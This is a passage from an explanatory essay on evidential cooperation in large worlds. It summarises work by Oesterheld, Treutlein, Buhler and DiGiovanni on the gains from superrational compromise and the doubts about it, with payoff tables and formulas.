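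Rare or hard-to-satisfy values fare worst. Suppose ten agents have different values, and each, working alone, produces a benefit of 5 by its own values. Any agent can instead run a popular project that produces 1 for each of the first nine sets of values and nothing for the tenth. One agent also has an unusual opportunity to produce 10 for the tenth set.

| What the agents do | Benefit to each of the first nine | Benefit to the tenth |
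|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 5 | 5 |
| All run the popular project | 10 | 0 |
| Nine run it, and one takes the unusual opportunity | 9 | 10 |

Everyone gains if the agent takes the unusual opportunity, but noticing it requires knowing something about values that hardly anyone holds. Running the popular project is easier and may bring more approval. Gloor points out that if people keep choosing projects that are good for the compromise without looking for the best one, some values can end up worse off than with no compromise at all. Variance normalisation would give the unusual opportunity more weight, but only if someone notices it.

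### Fairness when nobody can answer back

We have some reason to share Oesterheld's hope that ordinary fairness intuitions will work here too. In the virtual-bargaining experiments, many people found a plausible deal for a neighbour whom nobody could contact. When a small sacrifice brings a large benefit, a rough sense of fairness may be enough.

But those participants knew what a neighbour is and what it costs to repaint a house. People dealing face to face also find out when they have misjudged someone, whereas we would never get to correct a mistaken guess about a distant civilisation. If Ruth's idea of a fair split offends Tom, she will hear about it and can make a better offer next time.

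Oesterheld mentions an experiment by Satoshi Kanazawa and Linus Fontaine in which people's choice to cooperate or defect varied with subtle signs that their reputation might be at stake, such as a video image of another participant. Oesterheld also argues that superrationality rarely matters on Earth, because people usually deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheaters. If repeated contact is why most cooperation on Earth works, its success is weak evidence that the same intuitions will work without contact.

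People may have some intuitions that suit the new case. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky studied a two-player game in which players defected 97 per cent of the time when they knew the other had defected, 84 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63 per cent when they didn't know what the other had done. Superrational players would also cooperate more when they didn't know, because your choice can't be evidence about something you already know. But the usual explanation is that the players were irrational, and Oesterheld doubts that people reason superrationally in daily life.

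Shared culture also helps people settle on one of several good agreements. In another game adapted from Hofstadter, 20 people who can't communicate may each send in their name, and those who do win a billion dollars each if exactly five names arrive. If they all reason identically, their best strategy is to each send their name with a probability of one in four, which succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. If the letters they received were numbered from 1 to 20, they could succeed every time by all expecting numbers 1 to 5 to send in their names. That choice seems obvious to people used to starting from the top of a list, but beings with a different history might find another choice obvious.

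### What uncertainty does to the gains

Treutlein, who calls the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, calculates how much agents gain from such a compromise when they are unsure what the others value. In one example, there are two sets of values, and each agent divides its resources between the two sets. The gain depends on how likely an agent thinks it is that another agent shares its values, and there is no gain if everyone does, because there is nobody to trade with.

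The gain also depends on how quickly extra resources lose their usefulness. Suppose first that benefits grow with the square root of resources, so that four times the resources do twice as much good. Then

gain = √(1 + (chance of different values ÷ chance of same values)²) − 1

Treutlein also considers logarithmic benefits, where each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of good. The table shows the gains that follow from the two formulas, compared with everyone serving only their own values. The last column is for agents with a billion units of resources each.

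| Chance that another agent shares your values | Gain, square root | Gain, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

These figures assume that agents know how to help each other. If vague knowledge halves the good done by helping someone with different values, and everyone allows for this, the gain in the square-root case falls from 41 to 12 per cent in the first row and from 5 to 1.4 per cent in the second. So cooperation can still be worthwhile when agents guess poorly about each other's values, but it may lose most of its benefit.

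Treutlein's model also doesn't determine which compromise to choose. Treutlein proves that any compromise that leaves everyone at least as well off as acting alone can be stable, meaning that each agent's choice is the best one given what that choice suggests about the others. Nash's product rule picks one such compromise, and Treutlein thinks it might serve as a focal point. But the rule requires a no-deal outcome, and it isn't clear what that means when nobody negotiates. A smaller group could also sometimes do better by leaving that compromise and cooperating only among themselves. The model assumes that all agents start from the same probabilities before learning their own values, and Treutlein warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or undermine the whole analysis.

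### Whether we correlate with the right agents

Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperation can be worthwhile, even though our decisions are weak evidence of what distant strangers will decide, because there are so many strangers. Even if this kind of reasoning doesn't affect 99.99 per cent of agents, a billion might remain. If your cooperation makes each of them 1 per cent more likely to cooperate, you can expect 10 million more to do so.

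A more specific objection remains. Your decision is also evidence about what agents who share your values will do, so if you cooperate, they too will probably spend resources on other people's values. If most of the agents whose decisions resemble yours share your values, you are near the bottom of Treutlein's table, however many agents there are. Treutlein shows that doubting whether agents with other values reason as you do has the same effect as thinking that fewer of them exist.

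Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that this is probably our situation. For two agents' decisions to be linked, they must accept similar decision theories, respond to evidence in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Buhler thinks these conditions are so demanding that mostly agents with a shared origin meet them, just as two animals that look alike usually have a common ancestor. A shared origin would probably give the agents similar values too. If Alice plays a game after lunch, Buhler expects her decision to be linked with that of Alice before lunch rather than with that of a random stranger who accepts superrationality. If any linked agents did have different values, those values would be very hard to predict, so Alice would probably waste her effort trying to help them.

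Buhler accepts superrational cooperation in theory and admits to relying partly on intuition. Buhler now thinks *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) makes the same case better and supersedes the earlier piece. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. Oesterheld, by contrast, thinks that agents with very different values can make decisions in the same way, but concedes that no agreed theory settles the question.

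The comparison with Alice before lunch shows that one near-copy counts for more than one stranger, but strangers may far outnumber near-copies. Suppose each near-copy's decision is linked to yours a thousand times as strongly as each stranger's. If, for every near-copy, there are a million strangers with different values, the strangers matter more in total, and cooperation could be very worthwhile. If there are only a hundred, the near-copies matter ten times as much, and the gain in Treutlein's square-root example is about half a per cent. Buhler knows of no reliable way to estimate this ratio.
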